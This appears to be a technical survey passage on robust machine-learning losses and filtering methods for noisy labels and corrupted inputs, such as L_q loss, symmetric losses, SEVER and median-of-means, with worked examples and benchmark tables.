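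A class label is either right or wrong, whereas a regression target can be off by any amount. A wrong class label, such as "truck" for a picture of a cat, does damage because the network can memorize it.

### How a network comes to memorise wrong labels

A classifier produces one score for each of K classes and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, usually with the softmax function. Let p be the probability that it gives to the observed label. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, and its gradient is

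−(1/p) · ∇p

The factor 1/p gives the most weight to labels that the network finds unlikely. Raising a label's score changes p at the rate p(1 − p), so the gradient of the loss with respect to that score has magnitude 1 − p, which is 0.99 for a label at p = 0.01 and 0.01 for a label at p = 0.99.

With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the labelled class's logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the label. This is useful on clean data because the network learns most from its errors. But suppose a batch of 128 examples late in training has 13 wrong labels at p = 0.01 and 115 correct ones at p = 0.99. The gradient magnitudes then sum to about 12.9 for the wrong labels and 1.2 for the correct ones.

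Wrong labels do much less harm early in training than later. Suppose 40% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong at random. Of the pictures that show cats, 60% have the label "cat" and about 4.4% have each of the other labels. A network that has learned what cats look like, but cannot yet tell individual pictures apart, does best by giving "cat" a probability of 60%, so it still predicts the right class. The harm starts when the network learns to recognise the individual pictures with wrong labels.

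Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trained a network with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 40%. The average probability it gave to the wrong training labels stayed small at first, then grew quickly once the network began to overfit.

### Why absolute error tolerates symmetric noise

A classifier's target output is 1 for the observed label and 0 for every other class. If the classifier assigns probability p to the observed label, its absolute error, summed over all classes, is 2(1 − p).

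Ghosh and colleagues proved in 2017 that absolute error tolerates symmetric label noise. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) gives a short derivation. Let L_k be an input's loss if its label were k, and let p_k be the probability the network assigns to class k. For absolute error, L_k = 1 − p_k. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the losses over all K classes add up to K − 1.

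If the true label is y, symmetric noise keeps it with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the K − 1 wrong labels at random. The expected loss is then

(1 − ε) · L_y + ε/(K − 1) · (K − 1 − L_y) = (1 − εK/(K − 1)) · L_y + ε

This is the clean loss times a constant, plus another constant. When ε < 1 − 1/K, the multiplier is positive, so the model with the lowest noisy loss also has the lowest clean loss. The limit is 90% for ten classes and 99% for 100 classes. At the limit, the correct label is no more common than any wrong label.

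The proof works for any symmetric loss, meaning one whose sum over all labels is constant. Cross-entropy isn't symmetric, because the sum of −log p_k over the labels has no upper limit.

The theorem averages over all the labels an input could have received, but a real training set usually has only one label per image. A large enough network can still memorise that set, reaching zero training loss under absolute error by giving p = 1 to every observed label, including the wrong ones. The practical protection comes from the gradient of absolute error with respect to the label's score. Its magnitude is p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 at both p = 0.01 and p = 0.99. In the batch above, the gradient magnitudes now sum to 0.13 for the 13 wrong labels and 1.1 for the 115 correct ones.

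### Why absolute error underfits

Absolute error's weak pull on unlikely labels also slows learning from correct ones. An untrained network gives every class a probability of about 1/K, so absolute error initially pulls about 1/K as hard as cross-entropy, or 1/100 as hard with 100 classes. Under absolute error, an example whose label has probability 0.5 pulls 25 times as hard as one whose label has probability 0.01, so the network keeps improving on examples it has already half learned and learns little from the rest.

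In Zhang and Sabuncu's test on clean CIFAR-100 data, absolute error reached at most 38.3% test accuracy in 2,000 passes over the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. Small gradients can't fully explain the gap, because they used Adam, an optimizer that rescales its steps. The uneven weighting of examples probably matters more.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues found a similar gap with SGD. On clean CIFAR-10 data, networks trained with absolute error loss reached 88.8% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for cross-entropy. On clean CIFAR-100 data, they reached 16.7%, compared with 77.3%.

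### The L_q loss

Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a compromise, the L_q loss or generalised cross-entropy:

(1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1

At q = 1 it is absolute error, 1 − p. As q approaches 0 it becomes cross-entropy, because p^q is then close to 1 + q · log p. Its gradient is

−p^(q−1) · ∇p

so it pulls on the label's score with force p^q · (1 − p). The table compares the three losses, with q = 0.7, the value in most of their experiments.

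| p | Cross-entropy: loss | L_q: loss | Absolute error: loss | Cross-entropy: pull | L_q: pull | Absolute error: pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.37 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.14 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The exponent in the L_q loss works in the opposite direction from the one in an ℓ_p penalty, though the two losses are easy to confuse. An ℓ_p penalty would raise the residual 1 − p to a power, and lowering that power below 1 further limits the influence of badly fitted points. Lowering q in the L_q loss brings it closer to cross-entropy and makes it less robust. The two losses are the same only when both exponents are 1.

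For q below 1, the sum of the losses over all labels is no longer constant but stays within fixed limits. Zhang and Sabuncu use this to bound how much the noise can raise the loss on clean labels, assuming that training finds the best model. For ten classes and q = 0.7, the bound is 0.04 at ε = 20%, 0.11 at 40%, 0.28 at 60% and 1.14 at 80%. Random guessing also has a loss of 1.14, so the bound is almost uninformative at 80% noise.

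A truncated version of the L_q loss works like the truncated kernel. It is constant when p is at or below a threshold, set at 0.5, so those examples contribute no gradient. Since an untrained network would discard nearly everything, training starts with 40 epochs (passes over the data) on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, and the list of discarded examples is then updated every ten epochs. Chen and colleagues, whose Rockafellian method uses the same kind of cut-off, also report gains in classifying the sentiment of documents.

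### A penalty on spread-out predictions

*Learning with Noisy Labels via Sparse Regularization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) restricts the network's output instead of changing the loss. If the output is always a reordering of the same list of numbers, such as one 1 and nine 0s, the losses over all labels add up to the same total whatever the network predicts. In this example, squared error is 0 for the predicted class and 2 for each of the other nine labels, so the total is always 18. Any loss of this general kind becomes symmetric, and the noise-tolerance proof applies.

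A network that can only output 0s and 1s has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so SGD can't train it. Zhou and colleagues approximate this restriction in two ways, one of which is to sharpen the output by dividing the scores by a small number τ, the temperature, before the softmax. With scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the probabilities are 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26 at τ = 1, and 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 at τ = 0.1.

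They also add an ℓ_p penalty on the output probabilities. Since p already stands for a probability here, let a be the exponent:

loss + λ · Σ (p_k)^a, summing over all K classes

With ten classes and a = 0.1, the sum of the softmax probabilities, each raised to the power a, is 1 for a fully confident prediction and 7.9 for an even spread. A class with a probability of one in 10,000 still adds 0.4. The exponent has to lie strictly between 0 and 1 to have any effect, because the sum is always 1 at a = 1 and always K, the number of classes, at a = 0, since softmax probabilities are never exactly zero.

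The penalty discourages memorisation because its slope is steepest for unlikely classes. For a wrong label at p = 0.01, cross-entropy has a slope of −100 with respect to p. With a = 0.1, the penalty adds a slope of 32 at λ = 5 and 126 at λ = 20, so at λ = 20 raising the label's probability no longer lowers the total loss. Starting with λ that large would stop the network from learning, so Zhou and colleagues start low and increase λ about 50-fold during training.

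Cross-entropy fits the theory less well than squared error does, because it is infinite when a label's probability is 0. Two nearly identical outputs that give some class probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 differ by 4.6 in that class's loss. The bound for approximately one-hot outputs requires such differences to vanish, so it covers cross-entropy only if the probabilities are bounded away from zero.

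### Losses from 2026

Lemire Paquin and colleagues turn any loss into a symmetric one by subtracting its average over all labels:

L_y − (1/K) · Σ L_k

Applying this to cross-entropy gives the average of all the scores minus the label's score. This "unhinged" loss is linear in the scores and is essentially the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike. A symmetric loss adds up to a constant over all labels, so if it is convex, the loss for each label equals a constant minus convex functions. That makes it concave as well as convex, and therefore linear.

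The unhinged loss pulls on every label with the same force, however well the network fits it. Correct labels therefore keep their influence late in training, when cross-entropy would leave the field to the wrong ones. The loss can fall without limit, so the scores have to be normalised. A combination that the paper calls α-MAE mixes it with absolute error:

(1 − α) · (unhinged loss) + α · K · (1 − p)

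With 100 classes and α = 0.25, the smallest value tried, an example at p = 0.5 has, before normalisation, about 7 times as much influence on the gradient as one at p = 0.01, compared with 25 times under absolute error. On clean CIFAR-100 data, α-MAE reached 74.0% accuracy, while absolute error reached 16.7%.

*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) combines two terms. The first is the loss for the observed label minus a multiple of the summed losses for all the other labels. With K classes and a multiple of 1/(K − 1), this is the same as subtracting the average loss over all labels, apart from a constant factor. The second compares the observed label's probability p_y with each other class's probability p_k separately, using p_y/(p_y + p_k). Hu and Ma suspect that memorising a wrong label also raises the probabilities of unrelated classes,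 and this term addresses that. If a wrong label has a probability of 0.02 and an unrelated class rises from 0.001 to 0.02, the ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.5, and the loss rises. They call their two versions BEF and BQF.

*Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) attributes the underfitting of the L_q loss to its non-convexity. It replaces the softmax with another rule for turning scores into probabilities, chosen to match q, which makes the loss convex in the scores (though not in the network's parameters). In a two-class problem with q ≈ 0.71, the gradient with respect to the score for a label at p = 0.01 has magnitude 0.79 under this loss, against 0.04 for the ordinary L_q loss and 0.99 for cross-entropy. The new loss therefore learns faster but does little to reduce the influence of improbable labels.

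The accuracy results reflect this trade-off. At ε = 40% on CIFAR-100, the convex version reached 52.7%, the ordinary L_q loss 51.4% and cross-entropy 42.3%. On CIFAR-10 the convex and ordinary versions both reached about 83.5%, and on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST the ordinary version was a point better. However, the convex version's predicted probabilities were more reliable. Its calibration error, which measures how far those probabilities are from the actual frequencies, was 2.5% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 8.6% for the ordinary version and 33.5% for cross-entropy.

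### How accuracy falls as symmetric noise increases

The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean test data. The output-penalty rows and the MNIST cross-entropy row come from Zhou and colleagues, and the others come from Hu and Ma. The two groups' cross-entropy results on CIFAR-10 agree to within about half a percentage point, so the rows are roughly comparable.

| Dataset and loss | ε = 0 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
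|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, cross-entropy | 99.2 | 91.6 | 74.0 | 49.4 | 22.7 |
| MNIST digits, with output penalty | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 90.4 | 74.8 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| CIFAR-10, L_q | 89.3 | 87.3 | 82.3 | 68.2 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-10, with output penalty | 90.1 | 87.9 | 84.9 | 78.2 | 51.1 |
| CIFAR-10, BEF | 91.6 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 82.6 | 64.5 |
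| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 71.4 | 57.0 | 40.0 | 23.0 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-100, L_q | 64.6 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 46.1 | 20.8 |
| CIFAR-100, with output penalty | 72.2 | 67.5 | 60.7 | 45.0 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-100, BEF | 71.9 | 69.5 | 64.6 | 56.5 | 32.8 |

On CIFAR-10, a network trained with cross-entropy has an accuracy close to 90% times 1 − ε, the share of correct training labels. This is roughly what one would expect if the network memorised its training labels and gave each new picture the label of a similar training picture.

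With the output penalty, accuracy on handwritten digits barely falls as label noise rises to 80%. No method is that stable on photographs. On CIFAR-10, BEF loses 4 points of accuracy between no noise and 40% noise, and another 23 between 40% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, it loses 7 points and then 32 over the same ranges. These losses occur far below the theoretical noise limits of 90% for CIFAR-10 and 99% for CIFAR-100, so the noise-tolerance theorem is a poor predictor of where accuracy collapses.

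The amount of data probably explains part of the difference. Digits are easy to learn from few examples. Shah and colleagues reached 98.0% after training on only the clean 60% of 5,000 digits. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so at ε = 80% only 100 of them have the correct label.

### Wrong labels that follow a pattern

People confuse cats with dogs more often than with trucks, and researchers imitate such mistakes with class-dependent noise. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sabuncu relabelled some trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses, cats as dogs and dogs as cats. Only five of the ten classes change, so flipping 40% of the labels in those classes makes 20% of all labels wrong. The results can then be compared with those for symmetric noise at the same ε.

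| Loss, CIFAR-10 | ε = 20%, symmetric | ε = 20%, class-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 87.0 | 80.1 |
| L_q | 89.8 | 76.7 |
| Truncated L_q | 89.7 | 82.3 |

The L_q loss went from better than cross-entropy to worse. Under this noise, about 40% of the animals that look like cats have the label "dog", and the network learns early on to give that label a probability of about 0.4. The L_q pull with q = 0.7 is strongest at p = 0.41, so the loss pulls hardest on these wrong labels.

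In principle, absolute error still tolerates such noise if the correct label remains the most common one for each input, because the expected loss is lowest when the classifier puts all its probability on the most common label. Here the correct label leads the next most common one by 60% to 40%, compared with 80% to about 2% under symmetric noise at ε = 20%.

Knowing how often each class receives each label solves most of the problem of wrong labels. Forward correction multiplies the network's predicted probabilities by a table of these rates, then compares the result with the observed label. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and Sabuncu flipped some labels in every class to the next class. With the true table, accuracy stayed at about 71% at every flip rate from 10% to 40%. With a table estimated from the noisy data, it was 46% at the lowest rate and 34% at the highest.

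Selecting examples by loss has the same difficulty. Shah and colleagues gave all the wrongly labelled examples of a class the same wrong label and trained with a batch version of min-k that keeps the 60% of examples with the lowest losses. They compared it with plain SGD and SGD on the clean examples only.

| ε | Digits: SGD | Digits: min-k | Digits: clean only | CIFAR-10: SGD | CIFAR-10: min-k | CIFAR-10: clean only |
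|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.8 | 96.5 | 98.5 | 79.1 | 81.9 | 84.6 |
| 20% | 92.5 | 95.8 | 98.3 | 72.3 | 77.8 | 84.4 |
| 30% | 85.8 | 96.0 | 98.2 | 64.0 | 66.5 | 84.7 |
| 40% | 72.0 | 94.2 | 98.0 | 52.4 | 53.6 | 84.4 |

On digits, min-k's accuracy is nearly flat as the fraction ε of wrong labels grows. On CIFAR-10, its advantage over SGD falls to about one point at ε = 40%. Accuracy stays flat when training uses only the correctly labelled examples (the clean-only column), so the shrinking number of good examples does not explain the decline. A method that could recognise the wrong labels would have kept accuracy at about 84%.

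Human labeling mistakes are even harder to imitate because they depend on the individual picture as well as the class. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N contain human labels, which Hu and Ma compared with artificial noise on the same pictures. The noisiest set of human labels for CIFAR-10 is called "Worst".

| Loss, CIFAR-10 | Symmetric, ε = 40% | Depends on the picture, ε = 40% | Human labels, "Worst" |
|---|---|---|---|
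| Cross-entropy | 58.1 | 57.9 | 61.8 |
| L_q | 82.3 | 79.9 | 75.3 |
| BEF | 87.5 | 86.8 | 82.0 |

Cross-entropy is slightly more accurate with human labels than with the artificial noise, but the robust losses are 5 to 7 points less accurate. On CIFAR-100N, cross-entropy reached 49.7%, the L_q loss 51.6% and BQF 59.8%. The best robust loss beat cross-entropy by about 10 points, compared with about 25 under 40% symmetric noise.

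The gains are smaller still on pictures collected without deliberate corruption. On Clothing1M, about a million clothing pictures with real labelling errors, BEF reached 70.0% and cross-entropy 68.0%. On 50 classes of WebVision, a set of pictures from the web, BEF reached 72.2% and cross-entropy 65.5%.

### When training stops

Some of the largest differences between reported results come from the training procedure. Zhang and Sabuncu's main results use the epoch with the best accuracy on held-out validation data. At ε = 40% on CIFAR-10, cross-entropy reached 81.9% and the L_q loss 87.1%. In another test, they used a smaller network without data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures) and measured accuracy at the last of 100 epochs. Cross-entropy scored 62.4% in that test, the L_q loss 64.8%, absolute error 74.3% and the truncated L_q loss 79.1%. The L_q loss delays memorisation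 but doesn't prevent it, so most of its advantage can disappear without early stopping. Hu and Ma likewise found that the accuracy of the L_q loss on CIFAR-100 rose quickly and then levelled off or fell under several kinds of noise.

Plain cross-entropy with early stopping can do nearly as well as a robust loss, at least on easy data. On Fashion-MNIST, its accuracy at the best epoch fell only from 93.2% at ε = 20% to 86.2% at ε = 80%, where the L_q loss was less than two points better.

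Validation labels as noisy as the training labels can still be used to choose the best epoch. The error count is a symmetric loss, because any prediction is wrong for exactly K − 1 of the K possible labels. Under symmetric noise, the epoch with the best expected noisy accuracy therefore also has the best clean accuracy. But at high noise the measurement becomes imprecise. With ten classes and ε = 80%, a gain of nine points in clean accuracy raises noisy accuracy by only one point, and the clean accuracy can be estimated only to within about five points from 5,000 validation images. Noisy validation labels are less reliable under class-dependent noise, because a network that has learned to confuse cats with dogs also scores well on validation labels with the same confusion.

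The learning-rate schedule matters too. Lemire Paquin and colleagues ran most of their tests with a step size that shrinks gradually until the end of training, then repeated the CIFAR-100 tests with a constant step size that drops tenfold after 95% of training. At ε = 80%, this change alone raised the accuracy of the L_q loss from 21.5% to 38.5%. With 40% of labels flipped to the next class, the accuracy of α-MAE rose from 42.0%, below cross-entropy, to 65.0%, 16 points above it. A plausible reason is that large steps prevent the network from fitting individual wrong labels, and the short final phase leaves little time to memorise them.

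## Do the same methods protect against corrupted inputs?

Mostly they don't. A corrupted input can pull the fit so close to itself that its residual is ordinary in size, so a loss that limits only the influence of large residuals doesn't protect against it. Filtering on whole gradients works much better, and median-of-means can too.

### One misplaced decimal point

In a dataset of ten examples with inputs 1 to 10 and targets equal to the inputs, the correct slope for the model y = wx is 1. If someone records the input 10 as 100, the tenth example pairs x = 100 with a target of 10.

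| Loss | Fitted slope | Outlier's residual | Residual of the clean example at x = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.125 | −2.5 | 7.9 |
| Huber, λ = 1 | 0.104 | −0.45 | 8.1 |
| Absolute | 0.1 | 0 | 8.1 |

As in the earlier slope problem, the robust losses do slightly worse than least squares. Under absolute error, the outlier pulls on the slope with force 100, while the nine clean examples together pull with force 45. Three copies of each clean example would pull with force 135 and restore the correct slope, but an outlier with its input recorded as 1,000 would outweigh them.

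Statisticians call this leverage. For least squares with one input, the leverage of example i is

x_i² / Σ x_j²

Leverage measures how far the prediction at x_i moves when the target there rises by 1. For the outlier it is 10,000/10,285, or 97%, so the prediction there moves almost as far as the target does.

Selecting examples by loss fails for the same reason. At the least-squares fit, seven of the nine clean examples have larger residuals than the outlier. Iterative trimming with the correct ε of 10% would discard the clean example at x = 9, refit to a slope of 0.118, discard the same example again and stop.

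### A truncated loss from different starting points

A truncated squared loss that ignores residuals above 3 has its lowest value at the correct slope of 1, where only the outlier contributes and the total loss is 4.5. It also has a local minimum at a slope of 0.101, where the total loss is 32.7.

Suppose the algorithm alternates between discarding examples with residuals above 3 and refitting to the rest. If it starts from a slope between 0.07 and 0.13, it keeps the outlier and the clean examples at 1, 2 and 3, and settles at a slope of 0.101. From any other start between −2 and 4, it discards the outlier and reaches the correct slope in one refit. The first range is narrow, but the squared, Huber and absolute fits all lie inside it.

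Gradient descent with small steps is trapped more easily. The slope starts at 0, and the clean examples increase it until it reaches 0.07. At that point the outlier's residual drops below 3, and the outlier then dominates the fit.

A stricter cut-off sometimes helps. A cut-off of 2 works when starting from the least-squares fit, because the outlier's residual there is 2.5. But the outlier's residual at the absolute-error fit is zero, so no cut-off removes it.

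She and colleagues prove that the exact minimiser of a trimmed loss can resist outliers whatever their leverage. They report that the usual search from random subsets stops working well at around 50 parameters. Their faster procedure starts by flagging nearly every example as an outlier, then flags fewer each round. Its convergence guarantee requires that no small group of examples has leverage close to 100%, so it doesn't cover the decimal-point example.

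### What the gradient adds

For the loss ½r², the gradient of an example in this problem has magnitude |r · x|. At the least-squares fit the values are:

| Example | Size of residual | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| x = 5 | 4.4 | 22 |
| x = 9 | 7.9 | 71 |
| x = 100 (outlier) | 2.5 | 249 |

The outlier now has the largest gradient. The gradients sum to zero at the minimum, so a single outlier that pulls the fitted line away from the clean examples must have a gradient as large as the sum of theirs. Deleting the example with the largest gradient and refitting gives a slope of exactly 1.

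A correct example can also look corrupted because its gradient is large. In a large dataset, a correct example at x = 100 with an ordinary error of 0.3 has a gradient of 30, while examples with x between 1 and 9 and the same error have gradients of at most 2.7. A gradient filter may therefore remove the example that is most useful for estimating the slope.

With many parameters, the length of the gradient is not enough to identify outliers either. If clean gradients vary with standard deviation 1 in each of 500 directions, their typical length is √500 ≈ 22. Outliers whose gradients all have length 10 and point the same way are shorter than that, yet at ε = 1% they shift the average gradient by 0.1. They are easy to detect along their shared direction, because a typical clean gradient extends only about 1 in that direction.

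### SEVER

Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, turn this observation into a method that wraps around ordinary training:

1. Train a model on the current data in the usual way.
2. Compute every example's gradient at the fitted parameters and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction along which these centred gradients vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
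5. Remove examples with high scores and go back to the first step.

The version with a guarantee draws a random threshold between zero and the highest score and removes every example above it. Each example's chance of removal is then proportional to its score, so when the outliers account for most of the total score, each round removes more outliers than clean examples on average. The procedure stops when the total score is small enough.

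Stopping is safe because outliers can't shift an average much without raising the variance, which is also why variance limits work for estimating a mean. If the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, SEVER ends, with probability at least 90%, at parameters where the gradient of the true loss has length of order σ√ε, plus any error left by the training itself. The bound grows with ε, doubling between 1% and 4% outliers, but not with the number of parameters. For linear regression with d inputs, the theorem requires on the order of d⁵/ε² examples. At d = 500 and ε = 1% that is about 3 × 10¹⁷, while the experiments used 5,000.

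Those experiments date from 2018 and use linear models. For regression, Diakonikolas and colleagues designed outliers to evade the usual defences. The outliers all have nearly the same input and target, chosen so that their gradients at w = 0 cancel those of the clean data. Ridge regression then learns to predict zero for every input, although each outlier looks unremarkable by itself.

One dataset came from drug discovery, with 3,084 training examples and 410 inputs. With 10% outliers, SEVER had a mean squared test error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 without added outliers. The other methods included removing examples with a high loss, an extreme input or a large gradient. Most of them did worse than no defence because they mainly deleted good examples, which raised the outliers' share. At small ε, every method had a lower error than the one on the original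 data, apparently because the drug data already contained a few natural outliers.

The other real dataset, used for spam detection, consisted of Enron emails, with 4,137 training examples and 5,116 input features. Diakonikolas and colleagues tried 96 settings of a published poisoning attack.

| Enron spam, ε = 1% | Test error |
|---|---|
| No outliers | 3% |
| SEVER, worst attack | 7.3% |
| Other methods | 13.4% to 20.5% |

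One percent of this training set is about 41 emails, so even SEVER let a handful of examples more than double the error.

At 3% outliers, SEVER's worst error rose to 13.5%. The spam classifier used hinge loss, and some outliers had a gradient of zero after the first fit because the model classified them correctly. SEVER could detect these only after it had removed other outliers. With three rounds of removal instead of two, the error on the six worst attacks fell to at most 7.4%. This weakness should matter more for a large neural network that memorises its training set, since the gradient of an example it fits perfectly is zero.

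SEVER had some help in the comparison. The share of data that its rounds removed was set using the true ε, though the rival filters had the same information, and the ridge and classifier penalties were tuned on clean data. The attacks came from fixed families, so 7.3% is the worst result among those tried, and a different attack might do more damage. SEVER works best when the clean gradients vary by similar amounts in all directions, but real data often have a few directions of large variation, where clean examples can hide outliers.

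### Median-of-means with corrupted inputs

An extreme input makes its block's loss extreme, so the median comes from another block. In *Robust high dimensional learning for Lipschitz and convex losses*, Chinot, Lecué and Lerasle (2020) prove a guarantee for the min-max estimator with losses of bounded slope, such as the Huber and logistic losses. The guarantee holds whatever the outliers' inputs and labels are.

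The number of blocks K must be at least 7/3 times the number of outliers. Even if each outlier lands in a different block, four sevenths of the blocks are then clean. Since K cannot exceed the number of examples n, the guarantee stops at ε = 3/7, or about 43%. With s relevant inputs out of p, the squared error is at most of order

max(s · log(ep/s), K) / n

As in the earlier min-max bound, a few outliers cost nothing, and beyond that the squared error grows in proportion to ε.

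The same paper shows that an ordinary penalised fit with a loss of bounded slope has a good guarantee even if the labels have no finite mean, but the proof requires light-tailed inputs.

Chinot and colleagues trained a logistic classifier with an ℓ_1 penalty on simulated data with 1,000 examples and 400 inputs, where each outlier had all its inputs equal to 100,000 and a label of 1. The classifier's error on clean test data rose after a single outlier, while the median-of-means version withstood up to about 10% outliers. Huber regression showed the same pattern. However, a simple range check would have removed every outlier, because the largest of 400,000 clean input values is typically around 600, even though they came from a heavy-tailed distribution.

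### Contaminated training data and a shifted test set

Inputs can also change after training, for example when a hospital replaces its scanner. Distributionally robust optimisation addresses this by minimising the loss on the worst distribution within some distance ρ of the original one. This can harm training on contaminated data, because the worst-case distribution puts more weight on points with high loss, which may be outliers.

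Some earlier work added the outliers to the set of possible distributions. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) prove in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that, as ρ goes to zero, one such formulation reduces to averaging the largest 1 − ε fraction of the losses, which is roughly the opposite of trimming. For the losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 50 with ε = 20%, that average is 12.7, while the trimmed average is 0.25.

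They keep the two problems apart instead. An adversary corrupts a share ε of the training examples, inputs included, and the test distribution lies within ρ of the clean one. The distance is the average amount by which inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. For a linear model and a convex loss whose slope is at most ζ, such as the absolute, Huber or logistic loss, the worst-case loss at test time works out as

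clean loss + ρ · ζ · ‖w‖

Moving an input changes the prediction by at most ‖w‖ times the distance moved, and the loss by at most ζ times that change. This gives the second term. The argument fails for squared loss, because moving a tiny share δ of the inputs by a distance ρ/δ stays within the budget but adds a loss of order ρ²/δ, which grows without limit as δ shrinks.

The penalty handles the shift but not the outliers, which still distort any estimate of the clean loss. The algorithm therefore gives each example a multiplier β_i that tracks the slope of its loss, and at every parameter update it uses a robust average to estimate the clean mean of β_i · x_i. An outlier has a wrong multiplier as well as a wrong input, but their product is still just one bad vector, and the robust average can tolerate a fraction ε of bad vectors.

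Li and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss ends up within order

σ · ζ · ‖w*‖ · √ε

of the best possible, where σ² bounds the variance of the clean inputs in every direction and w* is the best parameter vector. The number of examples needed is roughly d/ε, and the labels can be anything. The algorithm needs ε as an input, and the results are theorems rather than experiments, so it is unclear how large the constants are in practice.

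### Wrong labels on perturbed images

Chen and colleagues tested Rockafellian relaxation on handwritten digits with altered images and some altered labels. Adversarial training altered the images by shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, so that the network learns to withstand such changes at test time. They compared adversarial training with and without reweighting the examples, using a perturbation of size 1 in training and several sizes in testing. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

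| Wrong labels | No test perturbation: plain | No test perturbation: reweighted | Size 0.25: plain | Size 0.25: reweighted | Size 1: plain | Size 1: reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97 | 96 | 93 | 90 | 86 | 83 |
| 5% | 63 | 95 | 83 | 91 | 95 | 90 |
| 10% | 57 | 97 | 88 | 92 | 94 | 86 |
| 20% | 58 | 96 | 84 | 90 | 88 | 83 |
| 30% | 26 | 86 | 74 | 81 | 98 | 77 |

Reweighting prevents a collapse in accuracy on unperturbed images. Plain adversarial training scores highest on the most heavily perturbed images at every noise level, but with 30% wrong labels it scores 98% on those images and only 26% on unperturbed ones. A plausible explanation is that the network learns to infer the label from the perturbation instead of recognising the digit, since the method computes the perturbation from the label. This works in training even when the label is wrong, and at test time the perturbation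 is computed from the correct label. If this explanation is right, the 98% is weak evidence of robustness.

Every training image received the same kind of perturbation, so the outliers in this experiment are still label outliers. Reweighting by loss does not specifically protect against a single corrupted input with high leverage. In the decimal-point example, starting from the least-squares fit with γ = 4, reweighting would remove six of the nine clean examples and keep the outlier.

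## At what point, and in what ways, do robust methods break down?

No method can reliably recover the right answer once more than half of the data are outliers that cluster together. Suppose that 40% of the measurements lie near 0 and 60% lie near 100. The outlier fraction ε is 60% if the clean values are the ones near 0, and 40% if they are the ones near 100. The dataset is the same in both cases, so any procedure that uses only the data gives the same answer and is badly wrong in one of them. Diakonikolas and Kane accordingly define adversarial corruption only for ε below one half.

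Many methods fail at smaller outlier fractions. Median-of-means needs a majority of clean blocks, and one extreme input can ruin a fit that minimizes absolute error. Other failures depend on the loss threshold, the starting point, the flexibility of the model or the user's guess of the outlier fraction ε. A few of these failures barely change the average loss on clean data, so they don't show up in a contamination curve.

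### Why scattered outliers can be a majority

Some of the experiments described earlier worked with 80% or 90% outliers, but those outliers were inconsistent with one another. With ten classes and 80% symmetric label noise, for example, "cat" is still the most common label for cat pictures, because 20% of them have that label and only about 9% have each of the others.

Fitting a single constant by minimising a loss that ignores distant points finds where the data are most crowded. With the truncated square min(r², T²), every point within T of the fit lowers the total loss by T² − r², and points further away have no effect. Tyler (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, points out that minimising such a loss is the same as finding the highest peak of a smoothed histogram.

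Suppose 10% of the values are clean and follow a standard normal distribution around 0, while the other 90% are spread evenly between 0 and 200. With T = 3, a fit at the clean group lowers the average loss by about 0.8, while a fit in the middle of the outliers lowers it by about 0.16. With plenty of data, the best fit is therefore about 0.2, close to the true value of 0. The median is 89, because all the outliers lie on one side. Tyler notes that if an outlier means a point unlike all the others, such losses withstand even 99% contamination.

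In regression, outliers are consistent with each other when some wrong model fits them. Label errors that are independent of the inputs don't favour any particular wrong slope, which is why d'Orsi and colleagues' method can tolerate 99% of them. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (Suggala, Bhatia and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar result for a nearly linear-time method, whose estimate converges to the true parameters even if the share of wrong labels approaches 100% as the dataset grows.

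### The sudden jump of a truncated loss

Outliers that share the same value can determine the fit under a truncated loss even while they are a minority. Suppose the clean values come from a standard normal distribution, every outlier is at the same distant point, and T = 3. The best fit is then near either the clean mean or the outliers' shared value.

| Fit | Average loss from clean values | Average loss from outliers |
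|---|---|---|
| At the clean centre | about 1 · (1 − ε) | 9ε |
| At the outliers | 9(1 − ε) | 0 |

The totals are equal when

(1 − ε) + 9ε = 9(1 − ε), so ε = 8/17 ≈ 47%

The outliers have no influence on the fit, which stays at the clean centre, until they make up 47% of the data. Above that fraction, the best fit jumps to the outliers, wherever they are.

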